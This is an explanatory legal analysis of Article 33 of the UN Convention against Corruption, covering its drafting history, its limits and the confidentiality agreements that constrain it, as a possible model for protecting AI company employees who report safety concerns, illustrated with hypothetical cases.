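# Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption as a model for protecting AI company employees who report safety concerns, and the limits set by confidentiality agreements

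## What are whistleblower protection and the UN Convention against Corruption?

A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through work, such as an engineer who tells an inspector about a cracked beam. Whistleblower protection is the body of law that forbids employers to punish people for such reports. The word "whistleblower" entered academic debate in the 1970s and 1980s, when the American consumer advocate Ralph Nader used it to ask when the public interest should override the interest of an organisation. Lawmakers have never agreed on one definition. According to *Whistle-blower protection and the implementation of article 33 of the United Nations* (von Soehnen, 2018), the most common academic definition comes from Near and Miceli. In 1985 they described whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or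 illegitimate practices" to people able to act on the information. Many statutes are narrower and cover only illegal practices.

The United Nations Convention against Corruption (UNCAC) is a treaty whose parties undertake to prevent and criminalise corruption and to help one another act against it. Under Article 33, they agree to consider protecting people who report it. The treaty does not address artificial intelligence, but it is attractive as a possible model because nearly every state has joined it and because, when von Soehnen wrote her paper for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), no international convention dealt specifically with whistleblower protection.

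### What AI company staff can see

People who build an AI system often learn of a danger before anyone outside the company could. The company trains and tests the model, while outsiders get only the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish about it and its tests. Few outsiders understand the technology. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) concludes that employees are much better placed than regulators to detect risks.

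Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical company that trains a model that beats its competitors on a wide range of tests. During a routine safety evaluation, staff discover that a user who tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards (jailbreaking) can get it to plan and execute cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think anyone could evade, and it misstates the test results in public. The employee who ran the tests would know the statements were false, but a regulator could not tell this from reading them.

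Governments can also find out by requiring safety evaluations before release, audits by outside firms, or reports of accidents and near misses. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold observed that the United States had made few of these compulsory. Audits also miss things that insiders catch. According to AIWI, whistleblowers in other industries uncover 40% of fraud, while internal audits uncover only 16.5%. But fraud is a familiar offence that leaves a money trail, so these figures are suggestive at best for new hazards such as a model that can attack a power grid.

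### Five questions for any whistleblower law

A whistleblower law must specify whom it protects, what they can report, who can receive the report, what standard their belief must meet, and what treatment they are protected from. A law can offer strong protection on four of these points and still leave a person exposed on the fifth, so all five matter for every law discussed below. The employee who ran the safety tests in Bullock and Arnold's example shows why each point matters.

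A tester who reports a safety concern may work for the AI company or a contractor, or may have recently resigned. UNCAC uses the broad term "reporting person" for anyone who reports a suspected offence, employee or not. UNODC cites a December 2023 resolution in which the treaty's parties described whistleblowers more narrowly, as reporting persons who report corruption in the context of their work. UNODC also warns that countries understand the word "whistleblower" differently, and that these differences can increase the risk to people who report. The question of whom to protect is still open in the United States, where OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* lists the types of worker to cover among the decisions that make AI whistleblower laws hard to draft.

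A whistleblower law's subject-matter scope is the range of wrongdoing or danger that a person can report and still be protected. A narrow law might list particular crimes. A wider one might cover any breach of a law or regulation, and a still wider one might also cover serious dangers that no rule forbids. Only the last would clearly cover the tester's report.

Von Soehnen describes whistleblower systems as encouraging people to report inside the organisation or to a designated body, such as a regulator or the police. These systems protect other external reports only in exceptional cases. A competent authority is a public body with the legal power to receive a report and act on it. A country may have an anti-corruption agency for reports of bribery, but the right office for a report about an AI model that can plan cyberattacks is less obvious. A tester who picks the wrong one may lose her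 protection.

An employee who reports a safety concern could be wrong. Her test might contain a bug, or a colleague might already have fixed the fault. Many laws use a test of reasonable belief, which protects a reporter who is mistaken but had adequate grounds at the time. If a law protected only accurate reports, she would have to complete the investigation herself before telling anyone with the power to investigate.

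Whistleblower protection is protection against retaliation, which is any harm done to a person because they made a report. The most obvious form is dismissal. The 1982 Termination of Employment Convention, which von Soehnen identifies as the first international convention to include such protection, covers only dismissal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would also forbid employers to demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass whistleblowers, according to CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. Retaliation can also be a lawsuit or the loss of equity, the shares or share options that AI companies often give staff as part of their pay.

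A report that meets all of a law's conditions is a protected disclosure, and retaliation for it is unlawful. The body that receives the report can also help prevent retaliation by keeping the reporter's name confidential, because the employer may then never learn whom to punish. This kind of confidentiality differs from anonymity, where nobody knows the reporter's name.

Lawmakers sometimes merge whistleblower protection with witness protection, but von Soehnen argues that they should keep the two separate. Witness protection exists to get testimony safely into a criminal trial, often by physically guarding someone whose identity the accused already knows. Whistleblower protection exists to help detect problems, and labour courts do much of the enforcement. A person can move from one system to the other, for instance if prosecutors later need a whistleblower's evidence. But a tester who reports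 a dangerous AI model may never be involved in a criminal case, and a law designed around trials would do little to protect her.

### The UN Convention against Corruption

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention on 31 October 2003, and it entered into force on 14 December 2005. It has 71 articles in eight chapters, according to *United Nations Convention against Corruption*, an overview by the UNCAC Coalition, a network of civil society groups that monitors the treaty. The chapters cover prevention, criminal law, cooperation between states and the recovery of stolen assets, among other topics. Article 33 is in the chapter on criminalisation and law enforcement.

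Membership of the convention is close to universal, with 192 parties as of 30 April 2026, two fewer than the Paris Agreement on climate change, according to the United Nations' *Multilateral Treaties Deposited with the Secretary-General Close to Achieving Universal Participation* (2026). The parties include the governments that matter most for AI development. China, the United Kingdom and the United States ratified in 2006, and the European Union followed in 2008, according to the entry *United Nations Convention against corruption* in the Dutch government's treaty database. The EU could join in its own right because the treaty admits regional organisations.

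The parties meet every two years as the Conference of the States Parties, the treaty's main decision-making body. The Conference adopted eleven resolutions at its eleventh session, in Doha in December 2025, according to the UN Information Service's *COSP11, DOHA, 2025* (2025). Such resolutions are not considered legally binding, but the UNCAC Coalition's *Analysis of CoSP11 Adopted Resolutions* (2026) treats them as the latest global consensus on corruption and calls for countries to work to put them into effect.

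One of the Doha resolutions, whose sponsors included China, the EU and the UK, is about using AI to fight corruption. The UNCAC Coalition found that earlier drafts called throughout for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but negotiators removed that language, and it now appears only in a footnote, in the title of an older UN resolution. The preamble mentions a need to manage AI's risks through regulation and human oversight, but no operative paragraph follows this up.

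States check one another's compliance through a peer review, the Implementation Review Mechanism. The original treaty had no such procedure. The Conference created it in 2009, and the first reviews began in 2010. Two other parties review each state, one of them from the same region, and UNODC explains that the choice is by lot. The UNCAC Coalition's *Implementation Review Mechanism (IRM)* sets out the steps:

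1. The state under review fills in a standard checklist about its own laws and institutions.
2. Experts from the two reviewing states study the answers and ask for more information where they need it.
3. The reviewers usually visit the country, if it agrees, or else meet its officials in Vienna.
4. With UNODC's help, the reviewers write a report of 80 to 300 pages and a summary of 7 to 12 pages, and settle any disagreements with the state.

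Only the summary has to be made public. The state decides whether to publish the full report and how far civil society groups may take part. The mechanism puts only gentle pressure on states because the parties agreed, when planning it, to keep it free of adversarial or punitive elements. Still, the UN Information Service credits it with helping 146 countries introduce or update anti-corruption laws and policies since 2010, though this figure does not measure whether the laws are enforced.

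The next phase, which begins in May 2027, may address that question more directly. The resolution that created it calls for a review of "implementation in practice" and lets reviewers consider information from civil society. According to *Coalition Welcomes the Adoption of the Documents for the Next Phase* (Huter, 2026), the parties adopted the phase's working documents by consensus at a special session in Vienna on 6 November 2026.

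### Three ways a company can keep information in

An employee who is thinking of reporting a concern has probably already signed an agreement that limits what she may say. Bullock and Arnold describe such agreements as common in the technology industry, and often so broad that, read literally, they forbid the reports a whistleblower law would protect. Two kinds of contract are relevant, as is one legal claim that doesn't require a contract.

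A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract not to reveal specified confidential information. The tester may have promised, for example, never to share internal evaluation results outside the company.

A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company, even using public information. The tester could breach such an agreement by writing online that the company's published safety policy is reckless, even if she revealed nothing confidential. OpenAI's exit agreements, which caused a scandal in May 2024, would have bound former staff in this way.

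A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. If the tester gave an outside group a file describing an unpublished training method, the company could sue her for disclosing a trade secret even if she had not signed an NDA.

Companies have honest reasons to want confidentiality. A training method can cost a great deal to develop, and a competitor who obtained it would avoid that expense. Bullock and Arnold, who favour new protections, accept that too broad a whistleblower law could let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a rival with impunity. But the same document may contain both the evidence of a danger and the valuable secret. A test report that shows how a model can attack a power grid may also show a good deal about how the company built the model.

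### Two problems for a person who knows of a danger

Many AI dangers are not illegal. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company in their example has broken any law. An enterprising prosecutor might make one of the broader US criminal statutes fit after a disaster, but until then the tester has no clear violation to report. Bullock and Arnold doubt that she would have any legal recourse if the company fired her for a confidential report to a government agency. OnLabor also finds that existing US protections generally cover only reports of violations of law. AI company employees complained of this gap in their 2024 open letter on a "right to warn".

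Law tends to lag behind new technology, and Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster, a file-sharing service that started in 1999. By the time the courts had settled whether its practices were legal, successors with slightly different technology had appeared and won their own early cases. The Supreme Court did not reverse those rulings until 2005. A six-year wait is harder to accept when an employee believes that a model could shut down a hospital's power than when the dispute is about music.

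The gap also predates AI. Von Soehnen gives the examples of a regulator who skips the structural checks on a building and a building without enough fire exits. Neither is usually a crime as long as nothing collapses or burns, but she argues that people who report such lapses deserve protection because the risk is serious and the lapses can be the visible part of wider mismanagement or corruption. Although her paper is about how states should implement Article 33, she looks beyond corruption offences here. This is a policy recommendation, however, and does not widen the treaty's scope.

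The other problem is that contracts may silence employees who know about safety concerns. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warns that AI companies can neutralise whistleblower statutes through the agreements they require employees to sign. Bullock and Arnold think there is some chance that a court would refuse, under existing state law, to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but they add that the threat of a lawsuit can keep a person quiet even if the company would lose. An employee still has to consider the cost of being sued.

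Each problem makes the other worse. A statute that overrides an NDA normally does so only for the reports the statute covers. If the tester's warning concerns a danger that no law forbids, the statute may neither protect her job nor release her from the NDA.

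## What does Article 33 ask of states?

Article 33 is one sentence long. Each state party "shall consider incorporating into its domestic legal system appropriate measures" to protect against "any unjustified treatment" of a person who makes a report "in good faith and on reasonable grounds". The report must go to "the competent authorities" and concern "offences established in accordance with this Convention". The treaty's list of definitions, in Article 2, includes none of these phrases, so states have some discretion over what each one means.

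UNODC's *Legislative guide for the implementation of the United Nations Convention against Corruption* (2012), written for officials who draft national laws, is the main official aid to understanding Article 33. UNODC warns that the guide is not an authoritative interpretation and tells drafters to check the treaty itself. It also advises caution about copying the treaty's wording into a statute, because national law generally has to be clearer and more specific. A legislature adapting Article 33 to another field would therefore have to write most of the detail itself.

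### "Shall consider"

UNODC sorts the treaty's provisions into three strengths:

- **Mandatory.** The usual wording is "each State Party shall adopt". The state has to legislate, either in all cases or when specified conditions hold.
- **A duty to consider.** The wording is "shall consider" or "shall endeavour to". The state has to look seriously at the measure but may decide against it.
- **Optional.** The wording is "may". The state is free to ignore the measure.

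Article 33 requires states to consider protecting whistleblowers. According to UNODC, a state should "make a genuine effort to see whether it would be compatible" with its legal system. A state can study whistleblower protection and reject it without breaching the treaty, but it would be in breach if it never considered the question. A ministry paper, a public consultation or a parliamentary debate would all be good evidence that it had done so, but UNODC does not prescribe any particular form. Article 33 sets no deadline and does not require a state to give reasons. The closest the treaty comes to requiring states to reconsider is Article 5, under which they endeavour to evaluate their anti-corruption laws periodically.

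UNODC's guide is inconsistent about the strength of the duty. In one paragraph, UNODC lists protection of reporting persons among the things states are "required" to consider, and in another it writes that states are "encouraged" to extend some protection to them. Edwards (2015), in *Whistleblower protection*, also writes that the article "encourages" consideration, which is a little too weak because states must consider it. In practice, though, it is hard to tell a state that considered protection and declined from one that did nothing. The Vance Center's *Review of International Standards for Whistleblower Protection* (2024) cites an assessment of Latin American countries in which half had inadequate protection for whistleblowers or none, yet all of those countries could still be complying with Article 33.

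States may go further than Article 33, because Article 65 allows parties to adopt stricter measures than the treaty provides for.

### Stronger duties in the same treaty

Several other articles deal with people who report corruption or help to prove it, and some of them impose firmer duties.

| Article | What the state has to do or consider | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 8(4) | Set up systems that help public officials report corruption | Duty to consider |
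| 12 | Take measures to prevent corruption involving the private sector | Mandatory, with a wide choice of measures |
| 13(2) | Make anti-corruption bodies known to the public and open to reports, including anonymous ones | Mandatory, with access "where appropriate" |
| 32 | Protect witnesses and experts who testify | Mandatory, within the state's means |
| 33 | Protect reporting persons | Duty to consider |
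| 37(4) | Protect participants in an offence who then help investigators | Mandatory, within the state's means |
| 39(2) | Encourage nationals and residents to report offences to investigators and prosecutors | Duty to consider |

Article 33 contrasts most sharply with Article 32, under which a state "shall take appropriate measures" to protect witnesses and experts who give testimony from retaliation or intimidation. The protection extends, as appropriate, to their relatives and others close to them. The measures can include relocating a witness, hiding her identity or letting her testify by video. UNODC explains that, read narrowly, this duty would cover only people who have testified or clearly will. It recommends that states also protect people who help an investigation but never appear in court. An employee whose report leads to a trial might come under Article 32 instead of Article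 33, but by that time her employer may already have dismissed her.

Article 37 can give someone who took part in corruption a stronger claim to protection than an honest employee who reported it. Suppose that an accountant helps his company bribe an official and later gives prosecutors substantial help. The state must extend witness protection to him, within its means and where he needs it. If a colleague refused to take part and reported the bribe at once, the state only has to consider protecting her, unless she also testifies. The practical reason is that a participant often has the best evidence and the most to fear from his accomplices. But a person's claim to protection under the treaty then depends more on their usefulness to a prosecution than on what they risked by speaking up.

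Article 13(2) creates a similar imbalance because a state must give the public access to its anti-corruption bodies but need only consider protecting the people who report to them. Anonymous reporting offers some protection, but it would do little for a tester on a team of four if the other three know who ran the test.

Articles 8(4), 12 and 13 do not expressly require private companies to have a channel for reports from staff. UNODC (2018) nonetheless planned to examine internal and external reporting systems under these articles in the treaty's peer reviews, treating such systems as a means of preventing corruption. Article 12 is the most relevant of the three to private employers, but a company with a good reporting channel can still punish the people who use it.

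### How the duty became weaker

Several proposals from around the time negotiations began in Vienna in January 2002 would have made protection compulsory, according to UNODC's *Travaux préparatoires* (2012), the official collection of negotiating texts. Turkey's, the plainest, would have required states to protect anyone who reported corruption by public officials or helped the authorities investigate it. Mexico proposed protecting informants and complainants as well as witnesses, in both administrative and court proceedings. A text from Austria and the Netherlands covered whistleblowers and witnesses who testified in criminal proceedings.

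By the committee's second session, in June 2002, these four states had joined Colombia and France in a single revised text. It still required states to protect witnesses and experts, but they would only have to consider using the same measures for victims and for people who had reported an offence but had not testified. But Egypt proposed compulsory protection for informants who testified in criminal proceedings, and India asked for a definition of whistleblowers and effective protection for them.

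Article 33 took its present shape at the fourth session, in January 2003, when an informal working group coordinated by Egypt gave reporting persons a separate article. The text kept the words "shall consider". Two other proposals at that session were not adopted. South Korea wanted whistleblowers to be able to claim a reward when their reports recovered or saved public money, and Chile wanted states to stop public bodies from punishing staff with unfair transfers or changes of duties.

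The records do not explain why the negotiators chose the weaker wording. The committee could not afford summary records of its debates, and the footnotes in which the secretariat noted governments' positions give no reason. Any explanation is partly guesswork, but two facts may be relevant. The UN General Assembly had asked the committee to consider "protection of witnesses and victims", and did not mention people who report. The negotiators also had an existing text to work from on witness protection, because the UN convention against organised crime, adopted in 2000, contained a mandatory article very similar to the one they adopted. No global treaty had an equivalent article for people who report.

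They also disagreed about what to call such people. A footnote in a November 2002 draft (United Nations, 2002) suggests replacing "whistle-blower" throughout with "effective collaborator", which Chile had proposed to define as any person or organisation that gives relevant help in investigating or prosecuting a corruption offence. Under that definition, someone whose report led to no investigation or prosecution might not have counted.

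The negotiators had a stronger regional model. The preamble of the same draft welcomes the Civil Law Convention on Corruption, which the Council of Europe had adopted in September 1999. Article 9 of that convention says each party "shall provide in its internal law for appropriate protection" for employees who report suspected corruption, so a state that considers such protection but does not provide it is in breach. *Whistle-blower protection* (Corruption & Economic Crime Branch, 2026) singles out Article 9 in its timeline of international standards as the most notable provision in the conventions before UNCAC.

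Article 9 also seems to cover reports made inside an organisation. The employee may report to "responsible persons or authorities", and "responsible persons" would naturally include a manager or a compliance officer. In other ways Article 9 is narrower than Article 33. It protects only employees, and only against an unjustified "sanction", which suggests a deliberate penalty. Article 33 uses the broader word "treatment". Both articles require good faith and reasonable grounds. A drafter could take the duty and the internal channel from Article 9, and the wider range of people from Article 33.

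### "Any person", "unjustified treatment" and "appropriate measures"

Article 33 covers "any person" who "reports". The phrase "any person" is broad and includes public officials, employees of private companies, contractors, former staff, customers and competitors. UNODC describes the article as being for people who observe corrupt practices or otherwise come into contact with them. Article 33 does not mention a reporting person's relatives, a colleague who helped collect the evidence, or someone the employer wrongly suspects of reporting, so a state that wants to protect these people has to add them.

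"Unjustified treatment" is broad enough to cover retaliation in all its usual forms. The word "unjustified" leaves an employer free to act for a genuine, unrelated reason, such as by dismissing a reporting person who has been falsifying expenses. A genuine reason can be hard to tell from a pretext, because the employer controls the personnel files and most people's files contain something that could serve as an excuse. National laws often deal with this by making the employer prove why it acted, but Article 33 has no rule on the burden of proof.

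Article 33 also has no rule on confidentiality agreements. Suppose a safety tester at an AI company gives prosecutors evidence that her manager bribed an official, and the company sues her for breaking an NDA. She would argue that the lawsuit is unjustified treatment. The company would reply that it is justified in enforcing a contract she signed. Article 33 does not settle the argument, and a state could comply fully with its text without deciding who should win.

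The treaty is much firmer about bank secrecy. Article 40 requires states to have ways to overcome bank secrecy laws in domestic criminal investigations of Convention offences. Under Article 31, a state cannot use bank secrecy as a reason to deny its courts the power to order the handover of financial records. The negotiators did not write a similar clause for employment contracts. UNODC comes closest to the subject in its guidance on Article 39, which notes that companies cooperating with the authorities may run into rules on privacy, confidentiality or bank secrecy. A footnote there refers to Article 33, but UNODC is describing a conflict faced by the company rather than the employee.

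States also choose what counts as "appropriate measures". UNODC suggests career protection, psychological support, institutional recognition of reporting, and a transfer within the organisation or to another one. Chile's proposal, however, treated unfair transfers as retaliation. The difference is presumably whether the reporting person wants to move, so a law that relied on transfers would need to require her consent. UNODC's examples do not include compensation for lost pay or penalties for the employer, but Article 33 does not prevent a state from providing both.

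### "In good faith and on reasonable grounds"

A reporting person must both act in good faith and have reasonable grounds. The second test concerns her evidence, and she meets it if a sensible person who knew what she knew could have thought that an offence had taken place. This is close to the reasonable belief test.

Good faith is harder to define. It may mean only that she honestly believed her report, which adds little, because people rarely disbelieve something they have good evidence for. But it may also mean that she acted from a proper motive, which worries critics of the test. The tester might report the bribe a month after the same manager refused her a promotion. Her evidence would still be sound, the bribe would still be real, and her anger wouldn't make the evidence any less useful to prosecutors. But if the law considers motive, the company's lawyers could focus the case on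 her resentment, and she could not know beforehand whether a court would think her motives pure enough.

The argument for keeping the motive test is that it deters malicious accusations, which concerned governments during the negotiations. In June 2002 India proposed that public officials should be able to claim full compensation for the harm done by frivolous or bad-faith accusations of corruption that proved false. But a reasonable belief test also excludes such accusations, because someone who invents a charge, or repeats one she knows to be false, has no reasonable grounds for it. The only additional reports a motive test excludes are well-founded ones from people with mixed or selfish motives, and it is difficult to see what the public gains by discouraging those.

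Some legislatures have accepted this argument. In 2013 the UK stopped requiring good faith for protection, though a whistleblower who lacked it can still have their compensation reduced. The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers requires the person to have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true. A new law modelled on Article 33 would be better if it dropped "good faith" and kept "reasonable grounds".

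### "The competent authorities"

Article 33 covers reports to the competent authorities and leaves each state to decide which bodies those are. Article 6 requires states to have a body or bodies that prevent corruption, and Article 36 requires bodies or people who specialise in fighting it through law enforcement. Either could receive reports, and an official note on Article 36 allows one body to do both jobs. But Article 33 does not refer to either article, and UNODC adds only that reports should go to "appropriate authorities". An employee therefore has to guess where to report unless national law names the office.

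Taken literally, the phrase excludes reports to a manager, a company hotline or a board of directors. This is a serious gap, because an employee who finds a problem will often tell her manager first. If the company dismisses her before she has contacted any authority, Article 33 does not clearly apply to her. The Council of Europe's wording avoids this problem.

Reports to the press fall further outside Article 33. Before the Doha conference of December 2025, the UNCAC Coalition's *Protection of Journalists, their Sources and Defenders* (2025) called on states to mandate safe and confidential channels for disclosing corruption, including to independent media, "in line with UNCAC Articles 13 and 33". States are free to adopt this, and it may be good policy, but a newspaper is not a competent authority in any ordinary sense.

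### "Facts concerning offences"

Article 33's tightest limit is its subject matter. It covers only reports of facts about offences established in accordance with the convention. States must criminalise some conduct, such as bribing public officials, embezzlement by officials, money-laundering and obstruction of justice. They only have to consider criminalising other conduct, including abuse of functions, illicit enrichment, and bribery and embezzlement in the private sector.

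The division matters a good deal to employees of private companies. According to a May 2003 UN draft, some delegations had "serious misgivings" about a binding duty to criminalise purely private corruption, and the final treaty only requires states to consider it. Suppose a purchasing manager takes kickbacks from a computer chip supplier in a country where private bribery is not a crime. On a strict reading, an employee who reports him is not reporting an offence established in accordance with the convention, so Article 33 does not apply to her. The state can therefore choose not to criminalise the conduct and, separately, not to protect those who report it.

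Two late changes to the wording of Article 33 affected its scope in opposite ways. The article first appeared as a separate provision in a February 2003 UN draft, where it covered "any incident" concerning offences "covered by" the convention. By May "any incident" had become "any facts", which seems slightly wider, since a suspicious invoice is a fact even if the person who finds it cannot describe a particular incident. The negotiators later replaced "covered by" with "established in accordance with", on the recommendation of a group that checked the text for consistency. The new phrase ties the article more closely to the crimes that states have actually created. Neither version covers a danger that involves no corruption, such as an unsafe AI model.

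### Later UN guidance

UN bodies have since added some detail without creating new legal duties. UNODC's *Resource Guide on Good Practices in the Protection of Reporting Persons* (2015) covers both members of the public and people who work inside an organisation. It uses examples of national law and practice to help states identify which features of their own systems could support or hinder protection. This makes it more useful to a drafter than the few paragraphs on Article 33 in the legislative guide. But UNODC describes the protection of reporting persons as a rapidly evolving field, and the guide predates most of the laws that matter to AI companies.

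In December 2023, the parties to the convention adopted Resolution 10/8, their first resolution on reporting persons. Its preamble refers to protecting any person who "identifies, detects or reports" corruption "and related offences" (United Nations, 2023). Both phrases are broader than the treaty's wording. The first covers an auditor who has detected a suspicious payment but not yet reported it, and the second is not limited to offences established in accordance with the convention. The preamble also mentions people close to those who report, whom Article 33 leaves out.

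The resolution is the first of these texts in which the parties deal directly with retaliation at work. They acknowledge that people who report corruption in their "professional activity and work-related environment" may face unjustified treatment and require appropriate protection. That wording fits a private company as well as a ministry. But protection should be "in accordance with domestic law", so the resolution changes little in a state with weak laws. The preamble also repeats the requirement of good faith alongside reasonable grounds, ten years after the UK dropped good faith as a condition of protection. Grasso (2024), in *The UNCAC Resolution on Reporting Persons*, treats the resolution as progress that needs further improvement. Civil society groups have since begun to check what states have done about it, and UNCAC Coalition's *From Principle to Practice* draws on responses from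 31 countries.

UNODC has published material for employers as well as governments. Its *Whistle-blower protection* page includes a 2019 guide for sports organisations, 2021 guidelines on internal policies in health care, and a 2022 course on setting up a protection programme in an organisation. The health-care guidelines set out steps for receiving disclosures and protecting the people who make them. An AI company could borrow many of these steps, since hospitals and AI companies both have staff who notice dangers before outsiders do.

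The newest guidance is UNODC's *Protecting Whistle-blowers* (2025), a toolkit for building national protection systems. In its introduction, UNODC credits reporting persons and whistleblowers with exposing corruption "and other forms of misconduct" that might otherwise stay hidden. That phrase is not in the treaty, and its use here suggests that UNODC now sees whistleblower protection as more than an anti-corruption measure. But if an employee has signed an NDA that forbids her to speak to a regulator, only national law can release her from it, not a toolkit, and Article 33 only requires states to consider passing such a law.

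## Does Article 33 reach reports about AI safety, and could it be extended?

Article 33 covers a report about AI safety only when the report is also about corruption, because the article is limited to "offences established in accordance with this Convention". It covers an employee who tells the authorities that her company bribed a safety inspector, but not one who tells them only that the company's model is dangerous, however serious the danger and however good her evidence. A generous reading of the rest of the article does not remove this limit.

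### The offences the convention covers

Articles 15 to 25 describe the offences. States must make some of them crimes but only have to consider doing so for the others, according to UNODC's legislative guide. The examples in the table are invented.

| Article | Offence | Must states make it a crime? | Example involving an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Bribing a public official, or taking a bribe as one | Yes | An executive pays a government tester to pass a model |
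| 16 | Bribing a foreign official to gain an advantage in international business | Yes for the payer, consider for the official | A salesman pays a foreign minister's brother to win a contract |
| 17 | Embezzlement by a public official | Yes | An official sells computing time that the state bought for research |
| 18 | Trading in influence | Consider | A company pays a minister's friend to obtain an undeserved exemption |
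| 19 | Abuse of functions | Consider | An official unlawfully leaks a rival's test results in return for a favour |
| 20 | Illicit enrichment | Consider | An official who buys AI systems cannot explain his new wealth |
| 21 | Bribery within the private sector | Consider | A company pays an outside auditor to leave out a bad result |
| 22 | Embezzlement within the private sector | Consider | A manager moves the safety team's budget into his own account |
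| 23 | Laundering the proceeds of crime | Yes | A consultant passes bribe money through a shell company |
| 24 | Concealing property that came from an offence | Consider | A colleague who took no part in the bribery hides the money |
| 25 | Obstruction of justice | Yes | A manager threatens a witness in a bribery trial |

Most AI safety reports don't describe any of the offences the Convention covers. A company can skip a test, weaken a safeguard or rush a release without anyone taking a bribe or stealing anything.

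Articles 21 and 22 are the most relevant to AI companies because, according to UNODC, they are meant for conduct entirely within the private sector. Under Article 21, the person who takes the bribe must work for a private organisation and breach their duties in return. The bribe does not have to be money, so an auditor who drops a finding because the company has promised him more work would fit this description.

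Article 22, which covers embezzlement, might apply to a security problem. The Convention's definition of property includes intangible assets, so a researcher who sold his company's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might be embezzling property that he held because of his job. A colleague who reported him would then be reporting a Convention offence. But Article 30 leaves the precise description of offences to national law, and some countries may not treat copying a file as embezzlement.

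### One engineer, three reports

Suppose that an engineer on an AI company's safety team learns of three things in the same month. She reports each of them to the public prosecutor, with emails and test records to support her:

- (a) An executive has offered a tester at a government institute a well-paid job if he passes the company's new model.
- (b) The law requires the company to send its safety results to a regulator. It has told the regulator that the model cannot help with cyberattacks, although its own tests found that it can.
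- (c) The company is about to release another model, which a user could easily trick into planning an attack on a power grid. No law forbids the release, and the company has not lied about it.

Article 33 covers her report of the bribe. Under Article 15, it is an offence to promise, offer or give a public official an undue advantage in order to influence how he does his job. UNODC notes that the advantage can be intangible and that the official does not have to accept it, so the job offer is enough even if the tester refused. If he works for a contractor, however, he may count as a public official only if national law treats his work as a public function or service. Otherwise, the engineer has to rely on Article 21, and her country may not have made private bribery a crime. Even when her report clearly qualifies, the state only has to consider protecting her.

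Article 33 does not cover a report of the false filing, because lying to a regulator is not one of the listed offences. The company may well have broken the law all the same. Article 25, on obstruction of justice, covers only the use of force, threats or bribes to interfere with testimony, evidence or officials in connection with Convention offences. Article 12 requires states to prohibit false documents in company accounting, but only where the purpose is to commit a Convention offence. The engineer's report would qualify if she also had reasonable grounds to believe that the company had paid someone at the regulator to accept the filing.

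A report about the lawful release of an AI model falls outside Article 33 on any reading, because there is no offence and no harm has occurred yet. This kind of report could also prevent the most harm.

In practice the engineer might write about both the release and the bribe in one letter. If the company then dismissed her, it could claim that it objected only to what she wrote about the release. She might have to prove which part of the letter led to her dismissal.

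An employee may also not know what kind of wrongdoing she has found. UNODC's *Speak Up for Health!* (2021), a guide for health-care organisations, argues that if a policy covers only corruption, staff have to work out whether something is corrupt before they report it, which can put them at risk. One of its examples is Irène Frachon, a lung specialist at a public hospital in Brest. In 2007 she noticed a growing number of patients with heart disease, all of whom had taken Mediator, a diabetes drug also taken for weight loss. After a long study, she told her superiors and the French medicines agency. The drug left the market in 2009, and police investigations raised suspicions of fraud by the manufacturer only after that. Frachon could describe the danger when she made her report, but she could not yet identify a crime. Fraud against patients is not a Convention offence in any case.

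### Wider national law

Any country could protect all three of the engineer's reports by passing a wider law. The convention does not forbid states to protect other kinds of report, and UNODC describes its mandatory provisions as a threshold that states are free to exceed. Article 65(2) lets states adopt "more strict or severe measures" than the convention's own "for preventing and combating corruption". A law about dangerous but lawful AI models is not an anti-corruption measure, so Article 65(2) does not cover it, but states don't need the convention's permission to pass one. A government that refuses to protect AI safety reports is not failing to implement Article 33, so the treaty's peer reviewers would have no grounds to criticise it for refusing.

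UNODC has already drafted suitable wording in a model clause in its 2025 toolkit. The clause covers wrongdoing that has occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur, and its list includes crimes, failures to comply with any legal obligation, and threats to "life, health, safety, or the environment". A whistleblower would not have to identify the correct legal category, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe the wrongdoing was on the list. The clause would cover the bribe as a crime, the false filing as a breach of a legal obligation and the lawful release as a threat to safety.

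The toolkit draws on answers from 82 states and the EU. Countries that protected only reports of listed crimes told UNODC that their laws excluded serious misconduct and left whistleblowers unsure of their position. Countries with wider laws often reported more disclosures and earlier detection of risks. This supports the wider approach, but the evidence is fairly weak because governments were describing their own systems. A UNCAC Coalition survey found that four countries still limit protection mainly to reports of crimes and corruption. Six protect only public-sector employees, so staff at private AI companies there could not rely on these laws even to report a bribe.

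National law has the most direct force because employees can enforce it in court. Several US statutes already protect people who report dangers that break no law. But this protection depends on where someone works, and LawAI points out that nobody can be certain where the companies that matter most in future will be. Two engineers on the same team could run the same test in different countries, and only one of them might be protected if they reported the results.

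### A conference resolution

The parties to the convention can also adopt a resolution about how to apply it. Resolution 10/8, in the United Nations' *Protection of reporting persons* (2023), goes beyond the words of Article 33 in several ways:

- It invites states to interpret "good faith" as a reasonable belief that the information is true, whatever the person's motives.
- It calls on them to let workers go directly to the authorities without first using an internal channel.
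- It encourages them to ensure that companies cannot use NDAs to hide corruption or to penalise people who report it to the authorities.

Grasso considers the interpretation of "good faith" the most innovative and significant part of the resolution. This interpretation answers the main objection to keeping that phrase, but the resolution only invites states to follow it.

All of these provisions still concern corruption. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement between the parties about what a treaty means is relevant to its interpretation, but it cannot give the words a meaning they cannot reasonably have. The parties could agree that "good faith" means honest belief, but not that "offences established in accordance with this Convention" include a lawful product release. They could still recommend protection for people who report AI dangers, but the recommendation would have no basis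 in Article 33 and would not be binding.

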